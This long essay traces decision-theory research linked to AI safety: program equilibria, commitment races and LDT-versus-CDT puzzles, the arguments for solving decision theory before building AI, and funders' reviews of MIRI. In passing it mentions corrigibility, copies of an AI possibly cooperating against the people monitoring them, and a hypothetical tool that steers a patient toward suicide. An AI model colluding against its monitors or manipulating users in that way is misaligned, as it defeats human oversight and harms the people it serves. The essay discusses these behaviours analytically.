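A program could also run its opponent's code and copy the result, but two programs that do this would simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld's solution, published in 2019, is to cooperate without running the opponent's code a small fraction of the time, say 5%, and to simulate the opponent otherwise. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 20 runs on average. The last program cooperates and each of the others copies that move, so both players always cooperate. Against such a program, one that always defects gets 3 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.10, which is less than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

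Oesterheld's program lacks FairBot's guarantee against exploitation but doesn't need to search for proofs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) showed that it and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. Oesterheld's method doesn't generally work with three or more players.

Tennenholtz had proved a *folk theorem*. Roughly, programs that check for exact copies can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could guarantee for themselves. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, proved a folk theorem for programs that simulate each other and share a source of random numbers. They also showed that without shared random numbers, such programs can't sustain every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

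### Bargains, threats and races to commit

Having so many possible equilibria is itself a problem. Suppose two programs can divide $10 if they agree on a split, and each accepts a split only after proving that the other will. Five dollars each is an equilibrium, but so is six for one and four for the other. If one program requires at least six dollars and the other at least five, neither finds a proof and both get nothing. Barasz and colleagues acknowledged that the natural counterparts of FairBot turn other games into bargaining problems like this without solving them. They expected three programs dividing a prize by majority vote to be harder still. Kosoy's later model of haggling doesn't single out one deal either.

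A program can also gain from being stubborn when its opponent can read its code. In Chicken, if your program always drives straight, an opponent that reads it and wants to avoid a crash will swerve. The other player has the same reason to submit a stubborn program, and two stubborn programs crash. An agent can even race to commit while it is still reasoning, before it works out what the other will do, because learning that the other has already committed would give it a reason to give in.

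Threats raise the same problem. FDT recommends refusing to pay a blackmailer, but refusing deters only blackmailers who respond to the code they read. A program that carries out its threats regardless will harm an agent that always refuses.

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that a player that ignores everything is like a piece of cardboard with "defect" written on it. The cardboard can't adapt to other games, and somebody had to decide what to write on it. If they chose "defect" because they predicted how agents using his timeless decision theory would respond, they were not ignoring those agents. He admitted that the theory was incomplete here because it had no rule for whose decision comes first when nobody has moved yet.

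Recent work tries to reduce the damage without settling who should win. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes a game so that everyone is better off however they play it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied ways to do this with promises that others can check afterwards. One way is a *token game*, in which the moves have no effect in themselves, but the players have promised to act on the result. Suppose that for each outcome of Chicken, including the crash, the players can find an alternative worth $1 more to both. They could play Chicken with tokens and then carry out the alternative to the outcome they reach. The incentives are unchanged, so they should play the same way, and each gains $1. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) constructed a token game for a version of Chicken with an extra option to concede.

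This approach doesn't require the players to agree on what would have happened otherwise, which is an advantage when they may be bluffing. But it works only if better alternatives exist and everyone can trust the promises, and the more stubborn player still does better than the other.

### One CDT agent among many cooperators

Dai's puzzle, in which a CDT program does better than the two TDT programs it might face, becomes more striking in a larger group. Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, discussed a version with 99 agents that follow *logical decision theory* (LDT), his name for the family that includes TDT, UDT and FDT, and one that follows CDT. Nobody can see anyone else's code. If each agent plays every other once, with the payoffs used here, the totals are:

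| | Each of the 99 | The odd one out |
|---|---|---|
| Code hidden, the 99 cooperate | 196 | 297 |
| Code hidden, the 99 defect | 99 | 99 |
| Code readable, the 99 are FairBots and the other always defects | 197 | 99 |

The LDT agents can't defect against only the CDT agent, because they can't tell which one it is. A commenter on Yudkowsky's page noted that they still do far better by cooperating than they would by defecting. But the CDT agent does even better than they do, which was Dai's point.

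Yudkowsky's first reply was to imagine replacing the CDT agent with an LDT agent whose algorithm is different enough that its choice isn't linked to the others'. That agent could also defect and get 297, and it would do well in Newcomb's problem too. The advantage therefore comes from being different from the other agents rather than from following CDT. This seems right, but it doesn't give the CDT agent a reason to change while it is in the tournament.

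Yudkowsky's other reply was that the tournament is unfair, because an LDT agent faces 98 others that will mirror its choice and the CDT agent faces none that will mirror its own. He compared it to a case in which an agent finds a $20 bill in the street, and Omega bombed an orphanage two days ago if LDT's output is to pick up the bill. An LDT agent leaves the money. A CDT agent takes it and says that both of them had the same opportunity. Yudkowsky conceded that because CDT counts even this contrived case as fair, it technically refutes the general claim that LDT agents end up richer on a strictly wider class of fair problems. He also granted that the tournament seems reasonably natural.

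Another reply is that the puzzle is only about group size. If two groups each want the best average score for their own members, the smaller one loses little by defecting because its members seldom meet each other. Dai answered that TDT agents don't get the same advantage when they are the minority. A lone TDT agent among CDT agents gains nothing, because they all defect against it.

The last row of the table shows how much the outcome depends on whether the code is hidden. FairBots that can read their opponents' code cooperate with one another and defect against the defector. Duclaux and colleagues proved a general result about intermediate cases, where programs learn something about their opponents but not everything. If each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but makes any move the player likes, pure equilibria produce only the outcomes of the ordinary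 game's pure equilibria, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect.

They also simulated populations of eight kinds of program with fully readable code, in which the more successful kinds became more common. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation, although universal defection was also an equilibrium. Some ended with only bounded FairBots, but in most, FairBots survived alongside unconditional cooperators, which score just as well once no defectors remain.

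Programs that read each other's code can also be modelled without proofs. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) gave each player an adjustable number, θ. A player's chance of cooperating rises with their own θ plus γ times the other player's θ, so γ measures how strongly each player responds to the other's setting. Each player then repeatedly adjusts their θ in whichever direction increases their own payoff.

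When both players start out cooperating about half the time, a small increase in your own θ raises your chance of cooperating slightly and the other player's by γ times as much. With the payoffs used here, your own cooperation lowers your payoff by 1 and the other player's raises it by 2, so the increase benefits you if γ is above 1/2. Selfish learning therefore moves towards cooperation when γ is above 1/2 and towards defection when it is below. When Todorov and colleagues also let training adjust the strength of the response, players that started with no response did not reliably learn to cooperate.

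## The reasons given for doing this work before building AI

When Soares began explaining MIRI's research to outsiders, some people who had read a lot of decision theory on LessWrong told him they did not see what it had to do with AI safety. This persuaded him to share *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* on that site too. Supporters of this work have argued that a bad decision theory could lead an AI into disaster, and that puzzles like Newcomb's problem expose gaps in our understanding of reasoning. Some also hoped that decision theory would reveal a simple core of general intelligence. Dai now thinks the difficulty of the subject is a reason to delay building advanced AI. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so an objection to one may not affect the others.

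### Disaster from a bad decision theory

According to Dai's summary in early 2026, the concern at the Singularity Institute was that people had to solve decision theory fully before they built advanced AI. Otherwise the AI might give in to threats, lose a race to make commitments, or fail to cooperate with other AIs, even if it had exactly the goals its makers intended.

Soares and Fallenstein showed how a CDT agent might choose badly in the version of their virus example where the researcher already has the AI's original code. Someone offers the AI a patch that would make it always refuse to pay the researcher. Accepting such patches is the safer policy, but a CDT agent assumes it can't affect the researcher's forecast. If it is certain that the virus is coming, it expects to lose $150 million with the patch and $100 million without it, so it would pay $49 million to avoid being patched.

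Someone can accept this and still think CDT is the correct account of rational choice, because which acts are rational is a separate question from which rule to build into a machine. At least one defender of CDT opposes building AI systems that always follow it.

### Whether an AI would repair itself

A LessWrong user named Eli raised the most serious objection to this argument in response to Dai's summary. Eli asked why people had to get decision theory right at the start, when they could leave so much else to the AI. The institute had expected a seed AI to find and replace its own flawed parts. Eli argued that if human researchers could see that a decision theory left an AI open to exploitation, or kept it from cooperating with distant superintelligences, the seed AI could see this too, then find the best solution and install it.

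Yudkowsky (2016) argued in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* that an AI that loses to humans at poker, or crashes when it sees a picture of a dolphin, will probably correct the fault as it becomes more capable. An AI that wants paperclips instead of human flourishing will not change its goal, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips. He used the title phrase for a property that can differ between AIs when each AI would want to keep the version it has.

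Goals are the standard example of something an AI would keep when it modifies itself, but Yudkowsky thought decision theories were another. A CDT agent would rewrite itself into a program called Son-of-CDT. This program differs from UDT, and neither would choose to become the other. Similarly, an AI that falls for Pascal's mugging because of its prior would, by default, give its copies the same prior. He said this was one reason MIRI studied decision theory and not computer vision.

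One commenter gave Eli much the same answer, that decision theories are probably more like values than factual beliefs, so intelligent agents need not converge on one. Another found this extremely unlikely, arguing that greater intelligence surely makes agents more likely to cooperate with their copies. But CDT agents wouldn't cooperate with a duplicate too far away for any signal to reach, even after rewriting themselves. The second commenter accepted that convergence would be incomplete and compared it to Bayesian reasoning, where people with sufficiently different priors may never agree.

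A self-improving AI would fix whatever it judged to be a fault under its current decision theory, but that may not include everything its makers would want fixed.

### Holding out for $9.99

In a 2018 discussion, Michael Cohen doubted that the remaining faults would matter. Cohen agreed with MIRI about almost everything else, but was more than 99% sure that an aligned superintelligence following CDT would bring about an "existential win". Cohen suggested moving resources from decision theory to other problems, such as ontology identification, the problem of finding what an AI's goals refer to in its model of the world.

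Yudkowsky replied with the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the proposer follows CDT and the responder follows a logical decision theory (LDT) such as FDT. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The responder simulates the proposer and finds that it gives in to any demand that it believes is firm.
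2. The responder therefore refuses every offer below $9.99.
3. The proposer predicts this and sees nothing it can do to change it. It offers $9.99, because one cent is better than nothing.
4. The proposer could replace itself with a successor that insists on a fairer split. But it predicts that the responder would ignore this and go on refusing, so it builds a successor that gives in too.

Cohen asked whether a CDT agent could protect itself by rewriting its code before any rival existed. Yudkowsky said no, because the CDT agent would expect the LDT agent to ignore that rewrite too.

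Cohen then asked how an LDT agent would decide whom to exploit. Cohen argued that it couldn't exploit every agent created after the first CDT agent, because some human has presumably followed CDT already, so the rule would cover every AI. Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents tend to build. Cohen replied that what they build depends on whom they expect to meet. If LDT agents would treat some kind of new agent fairly, a CDT agent would build that kind. Linda Linsefors, another participant, added that the successor could hide its history.

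Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if the LDT agent already exists and has the CDT agent's original code. Cohen's objection seems right against a rival that arrives later. If the successor really insists on $5, an LDT agent that holds out for $9.99 loses $5 as well. Holding out is worthwhile only if it discourages CDT agents from building such successors. The result therefore depends on whose policy counts as settled first, which Yudkowsky's theory had left open.

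Cohen also argued that an AI can secure humanity's future only if it can stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. Once it can do that, a better decision theory could help it only in dealing with agents beyond its reach, such as distant civilisations that might predict what it would do.

Yudkowsky thought the first advanced AI should carry out one limited task, which would prevent someone else from destroying the world with an unaligned AI three months later. He conceded that its makers could plausibly use causal decision theory (CDT) if the AI thought only about a narrow range of things, was not superintelligent in every field and could not freely rewrite itself. He still wanted them to understand logical decision theory (LDT), so that they would know which restrictions a CDT system needs. He compared this to choosing a sorting algorithm. He would trust a programmer who understood quicksort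 and chose mergesort because it is easier to debug, but not one who chose mergesort because it was the best method they could understand.

### Leaving the philosophy to the machine

Christiano proposed another way to avoid solving decision theory first. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2016 article, he agreed that these faults would not correct themselves. He suggested that designers could build an AI that defers to human judgement, including judgements that people would reach only after much more thought. Designers need a way to make an AI defer to people about values anyway, and the same method could work for decision theories and priors. He was not convinced that a temporary decision theory would cause a catastrophe in the meantime, because problems like blackmail did not seem to come up for the kind of AI he had in mind.

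Soares and Fallenstein had considered something like this in 2014. They answered that people would first have to trust the AI to work out what they would have wanted, and that existing knowledge might not be enough even for that. CDT isn't fully specified. For example, it treats an action as a single event, although a real computer might overheat while working out what to do. Their research agenda compared the problem to asking a machine for "good ways to update probabilities" before anyone understood Bayesian reasoning, when its makers would not have known exactly what they were asking for.

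Yudkowsky made a more general argument in 2012 for being sceptical of any plan to have an AI answer a philosophical question that its makers could not. He argued that such questions are hard because nobody knows what procedure would give the right answer, and that someone who had the procedure could probably find it with little computing power. To illustrate this, he asked people to imagine a program that needed a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will.

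Dai has argued for nearly the opposite. Dai thinks people should try to understand how philosophy makes progress, just as someone who needs to factor a large number should look for a method instead of trying to factor it by hand. In Dai's view, humans may already do philosophy well enough to find and correct their mistakes eventually, but they clearly do not already follow the correct decision theory. A commenter on Dai's post *On the purposes of decision theory research* objected that this is circular, because people would need a safe AI to solve the problem and a solution to build the safe AI. Dai saw no feasible alternative, because other kinds of progress would outpace philosophy if superintelligent AI did not do philosophy too.

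Dai also thinks there is a serious risk that an AI could do the philosophy badly. For instance, it might simulate another agent for too long before committing, which would give that agent a reason to commit first to a deal in its own favour.

Christiano's proposal still seems the most promising answer to the danger argument, because it reduces two problems to one. But an AI that defers to people could make an irreversible commitment before they have worked out what to tell it. One commenter on Eli's question suggested that such an AI should avoid actions that depend on decision theories people might later reject.

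### Gaps in the theory of reasoning

Rob Bensinger of MIRI said the puzzles of decision theory mattered because they showed that people did not understand what good reasoning is. Someone might build a machine that reasons about probabilities without knowing probability theory, as evolution built humans, but they could not predict which designs would work or find the underlying cause when one failed. Similarly, a rocket engineer doesn't spend the day thinking about the law of gravity, but would find the job much harder without knowing it. Bensinger denied that MIRI worked on decision theory to make sure AI systems would use the right one. The institute would be satisfied if good reasoning arose by accident, as long as the system was safe and its makers could understand the parts that mattered for safety.

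Soares explained the connection by describing a function that takes an AI's next action and returns how good the universe will be if the AI takes it. The AI has to find an action that makes the result large. It needs a theory of logical uncertainty because it can't calculate the function exactly, and a decision theory to define "if the AI takes it".

The 2014 agenda was an attempt to fill such gaps. It covered six topics in three groups:

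| Group | Topic | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Highly reliable agent designs | Realistic world models | How an agent should learn about a world that contains it, and how to locate the objects of its goals in its model |
| Highly reliable agent designs | Decision theory | What would happen if an agent acted differently, and what this implies about other algorithms |
| Highly reliable agent designs | Logical uncertainty | How to reason about possibilities that logic has not yet ruled out, and which prior to start from |
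| Highly reliable agent designs | Vingean reflection | How to trust a smarter successor despite Löb's theorem |
| Error-tolerant agent designs | Corrigibility | How to make an agent accept correction, change goals on request without seeking or resisting the change, and have little impact on the world |
| Value specification | Value learning | How to notice what training examples leave unclear, infer what operators want, and act when unsure what is right |

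Soares and Fallenstein chose topics that few people were working on and that researchers could make progress on immediately. They left out software verification, although they thought it crucial, because it already had an active research community. They also wanted topics that would help people align an AI and that people couldn't safely hand over to one. Corrigibility is the clearest example, because people shouldn't rely on an AI that has reasons to deceive them to design one that doesn't.

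Proponents of this work argued that testing an AI would not be enough. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A superintelligent AI might find solutions that its makers were even less likely to foresee.

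Chess was their example of what theory could add. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a machine's steps follow necessarily from one another and chess moves do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can do this, but programmers who know about the tree know what their shortcuts are meant to approximate.

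A reader who worked on machine learning doubted that the new theories would help in the same way. UDT and logical induction are little use for understanding AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and the reader expected the same of the first powerful AI systems. People could then use those systems to help with the theory before building much stronger ones. Another reader replied that probability theory, game theory and CDT had all helped people build programs like AlphaGo. The question was whether the new theories would succeed as well as the old ones, and in time.

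The spread of neural networks doesn't refute the argument about gaps, because Soares and Fallenstein had warned that people might build a superintelligent AI from methods that nobody fully understood. But Bensinger wanted the theory to guide design decisions before they became hard to reverse, and developers have since made many of those decisions without it.

### A simple core of intelligence

In the 2026 discussion, one commenter recalled that before language models, general intelligence had seemed more likely to have a simple core than to be a complicated collection of skills. Decision theory would have been an obvious place to look for that core. Another commenter cited AIXI as an example of the same approach and contrasted it with the trial and error of animal breeding.

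This probably explains some people's interest, but it fits poorly with Yudkowsky's 2002 criticism of the search for a single essence of intelligence. The 2014 agenda is closer to the idea, since Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess.

Of the reasons given for this work, the success of large neural networks counts most against the idea that decision theory would reveal the core of intelligence, though a simple theory could still describe what such networks approximate. If decision theory did reveal that core, it would also help people build dangerous AI sooner. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that their research could make intelligent systems easier to design, but argued that it would help far more with alignment. They thought people might build a superintelligent AI without the theory but were unlikely to align one without it.

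### Difficulty as a reason to wait

In *On the purposes of decision theory research*, Dai already doubted that humans would settle decision theory in the foreseeable future. Dai wished the world could agree not to build advanced AI until people had studied its safety exhaustively, but thought this was not feasible. By 2026 Dai thought decision theory helped alignment mainly indirectly, by showing how hard the problem is and that people are unlikely to get it right unless they pause or stop AI development.

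Dai argued in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that we are still very far from knowing what rationality and morality consist of, so the most important thing is to keep our options open. Dai has also argued that company leaders and governments are unlikely to release an AI while they can see an unsolved safety problem, but may well release one if the problem is too obscure for them to recognise. In Dai's view, decision theory seems obscure enough to be missed, so explaining why it is hard might make them more careful.

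Difficulty is a reason to wait only if a wrong answer would do damage that neither the AI nor its makers could repair, so Dai's argument depends on the argument about disaster. It also gives little idea of how long to wait. Fourteen years after the first version of UDT, Dai listed seven problems that were still unsolved.

### Whether the focus was an accident

Dai started the 2026 discussion by writing that it looked like "a fluke" that decision theory, and UDT in particular, had become central to AI safety. Dai had noticed little interest in the subject at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where Yudkowsky has less influence. Academic philosophers study decision theory without Yudkowsky's encouragement, but few care about UDT. Dai was puzzled to be living in what seemed a rare version of history, in which this work had brought Dai recognition.

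Several people disagreed. One thought many of the questions become obvious once people start thinking about digital minds and simulations, so ideas like FDT would have become popular anyway. They also said decision theory came up fairly often in conversations with safety researchers at AI companies, for example about whether copies of an AI might work together against the people monitoring them. Dai had seen no sign of this in the companies' public statements. Another commenter found a single page about decision theory on Anthropic's website and none on OpenAI's.

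A different reply was that anyone who wanted to prevent dangers from AI before it was built had to believe that mathematics could already describe it. Decision theory offered a way to do this. It also encouraged people to imagine an AI that is powerful from the start and follows its instructions too literally, which made AI seem dangerous. On this view, the most persuasive early advocate of AI safety was bound to be interested in decision theory.

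Dai replied that Yudkowsky had delayed publishing TDT partly to test would-be AI researchers. Yudkowsky told them that Newcomb's problem mattered for self-modifying AI and that he knew it had a solution, then waited to see who could find it. Dai said nobody at the Singularity Institute came close before Dai posted UDT. Dai had been interested in both AI safety and decision theory but had not connected them until Yudkowsky dropped hints. Dai had also accepted the standard view that rational people take both boxes. Dai thought that without Yudkowsky, someone might still have invented something like UDT, but it would have been one idea among many.

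Soares and Fallenstein credit the philosopher David Gauthier with arguing in 1994 for choosing whole policies, and they cite a proposal similar to UDT that Christopher Meacham published in 2010. They also say that Wolfgang Spohn independently reached the idea of varying an algorithm's output instead of a physical act. The main ideas behind UDT were therefore likely to appear sooner or later. But this academic work did not make decision theory central to AI safety, and Dai is probably right that Yudkowsky was largely responsible for that.

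## How reviewers and funders judged the research, and what became of it

GiveWell, which recommends charities, had received repeated requests to evaluate the Singularity Institute. Its co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, declined to recommend the institute in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, which he posted on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. Four years later, another organisation under his direction reviewed the institute in much more detail and gave it half a million dollars despite reaching an unfavourable verdict.

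### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

Karnofsky (2012) imagined that the institute had built a superintelligent AI, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that its goals were friendly. He still thought there was more than a 90% chance of disaster if the institute switched it on. He quoted Dai, who had compared the task with cryptography, where researchers with decades of practice still publish security proofs that contain errors or use a faulty definition of security. The makers of the AI would have neither such practice nor experiments to correct their theory.

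Karnofsky preferred what he called a *tool*, such as Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows you the best one but doesn't drive the car. An *agent* works out which action would do most to increase some quantity and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but only reports the result. He thought a general AI built as a tool could help people learn how to make agents safe, which might make all earlier theory about agent safety unnecessary. It bothered him that the institute seemed to assume any advanced AI would be an agent.

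He also saw a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He had earlier compared some of its work to designing Facebook before anyone used the Internet.

He criticised the organisation just as severely. He said it had few impressive endorsements and published little, and its staff seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI theory. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget. He advised donors to withhold their money. He thought the research would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, but that any effect it did have would be to increase the risk.

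Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, accepted much of the criticism of its management and agreed that its arguments were often vague. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, he recalled that when he phoned the institute's advisers after his appointment, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. But in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) pointed out that the institute had always said friendly AI was very hard. A high chance of failure was a reason to stop only if there was a better option, so the main disagreement was over whether tools were safer.

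Yudkowsky answered that building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He argued that no human could check a tool's claim that a DNA sequence would produce a cure for cancer. People might then ask for plans they could understand, but the tool would still have to choose what to tell them. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the patient will certainly die soon, because it predicts that the patient will respond by committing suicide, which would get rid of the disease at no cost.

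A systems administrator in the comments doubted that people would use AI only as a tool. The administrator often wrote programs that only answered a question, then let them act with as little human input as possible once the answers were reliable. Companies later did something similar with language models, offering them first mainly as assistants that answer questions and then giving them the means to act. Karnofsky was right that very capable AI could arrive without anyone writing down a utility function for it, but people did not limit it to use as a tool.

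### Five pieces of research under review

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell and had made AI risk one of its main concerns. Few people had the background to judge MIRI's research, so Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. It then recruited eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. Its own technical advisers, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk for Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

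Four of the five results were about logical uncertainty. The other, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was software for reasoning in a formal logic about proofs in that same logic, as a program might need to do before approving its successor. None of the five was about decision theory, so the review did little to test TDT or UDT. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to avoid having Christiano's colleagues judge research he had helped produce.

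Soares sent in predictions before the reviews began. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI*, papers, later published them with his replies. The table compares his forecasts for the outside reviewers with the general verdict:

| Subject of the work | Bad | Indifferent | Good | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A logic that reasons about its own proofs | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |
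| Probabilities that respect logical relations | 20% | 60% | 20% | Not trivial, but unimpressive |
| Learning patterns when answers arrive late | 35% | 57% | 8% | Not trivial, but unimpressive |
| Estimating answers to hard computational problems | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |

The fifth result was logical induction. MIRI had not written it up yet and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

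Even the most successful paper did not persuade the advisers that the research would make AI safer. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start a project like it immediately. But one adviser expected advanced AI to rely mostly on rules of thumb, and doubted that problems with formal proofs would matter to it. Soares agreed that practical AI would not be based on logic, but answered that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that doesn't work.

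The same disagreement came up over what to study instead. One adviser preferred research like the work on double Q-learning, which corrected Q-learning's tendency to overestimate how good a situation is and improved real systems. Soares liked this kind of research too, but thought others would do it without MIRI. He was much more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research could do more to change which kind of AI people build first. Events have gone against him on that last point, since developers went on to build ever larger neural networks.

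Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. It compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce the danger from advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. Of the advisers, Christiano had thought about these questions longest and tended to be the most optimistic.

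It therefore gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. It said it still made a grant because its judgement might be wrong, MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem when almost nobody else was working on it, and MIRI's staff had spent a lot of time on the review. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far.

Soares conceded that the two papers reviewers found unimpressive were not very interesting on their own. One gave a way to respect logical relations between statements, and the other gave a way to learn from patterns in what turned out to be true. The simple methods for doing these two things were incompatible, and trying to combine their advantages led to logical induction. Most of the reviewers had judged the two papers without seeing logical induction, MIRI's strongest result.

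### Dewey's estimates in 2017

Dewey published a fuller assessment of the theoretical work the following year, when he was leading Open Philanthropy's technical work on AI safety. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for it. The version he found most convincing was that people may be unable to intervene once an advanced AI is running, and that designers who don't understand good reasoning will make many mistakes, some of which could be catastrophic. He agreed that AIXI and CDT were unsatisfactory descriptions of how an AI should reason and choose. His doubts were about whether better descriptions would help, and he gave rough probabilities:

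| Claim | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
| The theories will apply to early advanced AI | About 25% |
| Mature theories would significantly help people build aligned AI, if they did little other alignment research | About 20% |
| Other research, especially teaching AI to reason as people do, is more promising | About 75% |
| Mature theories would significantly help, once other research is taken into account | About 10% |

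The 25% came mainly from the lack of any precedent. Dewey thought MIRI was looking for *complete axiomatic* descriptions, sets of axioms that fully describe some part of reasoning and are chosen because the axioms or their consequences are desirable. He had found no case in which such a description had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system, or design a system to avoid one. AIXI was the closest example. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for. Even if someone could describe a neural network as an approximation to Solomonoff's method, that might not reveal how the network would fail.

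He also counted AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm as evidence. Poor communication could explain some of it, because MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style. But the reviewers had mostly understood what the papers were trying to do, and researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility.

The alternative Dewey favoured came largely from Christiano. Developers would train an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to consult them when unsure. Even a rough idea of what people want would be enough for the AI to know that they would rather be asked than killed. Christiano compared the right behaviour to a target inside a "massive crater of 'good enough' behaviors". Dewey thought that if this approach worked, MIRI's theories would add little. He acknowledged that his argument was loose, and that learned reasoning might be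 much harder to keep safe in an AI far more capable than humans.

Few other funders were likely to support the theory, so despite his figure of 10%, he wanted enough of the work to continue for people to learn whether he was wrong. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that.

Dewey made an exception for decision theory, at least as philosophy. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI had taken the subject a very significant step forward, and thought few philosophers said so because of social dynamics and poor communication. He based this mostly on conversations with a very few philosophers who had studied the work seriously, and partly on the absence of good objections. The second reason soon weakened, as Schwarz published objections to FDT in 2018 and MacAskill did the same in 2019. Dewey's praise did not extend to safety, since his 10% covered decision theory along with the rest.

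Soares called Dewey's summary of the case decent but changed its emphasis. He did not expect every serious flaw to cause a catastrophe, because a flawed AI would most likely fail to work. He worried more about early decisions that look small but are hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this was still causing security flaws decades later. When Dewey asked which failures the theory would prevent, Soares replied that particular problems usually had no simple link to particular failures, and that a better understanding of AI should help with many of them.

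Soares pointed to Bayes, Turing, Shannon and Pearl to show that basic theory could be useful. Most of these examples don't really answer Dewey, because they describe parts of reasoning or computation and not a complete agent. Shannon's ideal chess player comes closer, but chess has fixed rules and a known goal. The examples still suggest that partial theories could be worth having, even if Dewey was right about complete ones.

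### A second opinion on logical induction

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the change largely to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom the funder considered outstanding. The funder had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

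Its advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now thought there was a better case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One review of one result is not much evidence about a whole research programme, but the 2016 review also had large gaps. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) reports a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years in February 2019, which brought the three awards to about $6.9 million.

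### MIRI turns to other things

MIRI was moving away from the 2014 agenda. In November 2018 it announced that it was also pursuing new research directions and would keep most of the results private by default, which left outsiders with little to judge. In December 2020 it reported that this newer research had largely failed, meaning that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. That assessment did not cover the older work on agent foundations, which a smaller group had continued.

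In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. The agent foundations team left later that year.

The research has continued elsewhere, with new work published in 2025 and 2026. Demski, formerly of MIRI, wrote about agents that trust themselves. Wyeth, Hutter and a team mostly from Google wrote about agents that are part of their world. Duclaux and colleagues wrote about programs that read each other's code.

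Computer scientists have mostly taken up the parts of this research that they could state as ordinary problems in learning theory, logic or game theory. UDT and FDT have had less success among philosophers, despite the 2020 *Journal of Philosophy* paper. This roughly fits Dewey's view that communication was part of the problem, but the unanswered questions about logical counterfactuals explain it at least as well.

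### Ngo's retrospective and Dai's objection

In a 2026 history of AI alignment, Richard Ngo, who joined the AI company DeepMind in 2018, judged the early period much more favourably. He called the early LessWrong community "a beacon of intellectual clarity". He thought its work on anthropic reasoning, decision theory and cooperation through Löb's theorem contained very deep insights, although nobody had yet built on them in ways that made their depth obvious. He also reported that a logic professor had called the 2013 paper on probabilities about probabilities groundbreaking and fit for every logic textbook.

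Ngo now does agent foundations research and acknowledged that this gives him a stake in the argument, but he was fairly dismissive of the subject for his first five years in AI safety. He changed his mind partly because other alignment research had helped companies build more capable AI. He considers agent foundations the only part of the field that consistently aims at new scientific concepts, and so the only part that is reliably good to promote.

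He accused Open Philanthropy of giving money according to prestige. In 2017 it awarded $3.75 million to MIRI, nearly $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI. He thought Dewey had deferred to AI researchers who did not yet take the danger seriously. This is only partly fair. Dewey did count these researchers' lack of interest against MIRI, but he also cited the lack of any precedent and the promise of Christiano's alternative. He gave particular weight to Open Philanthropy's advisers, who did take the danger seriously.

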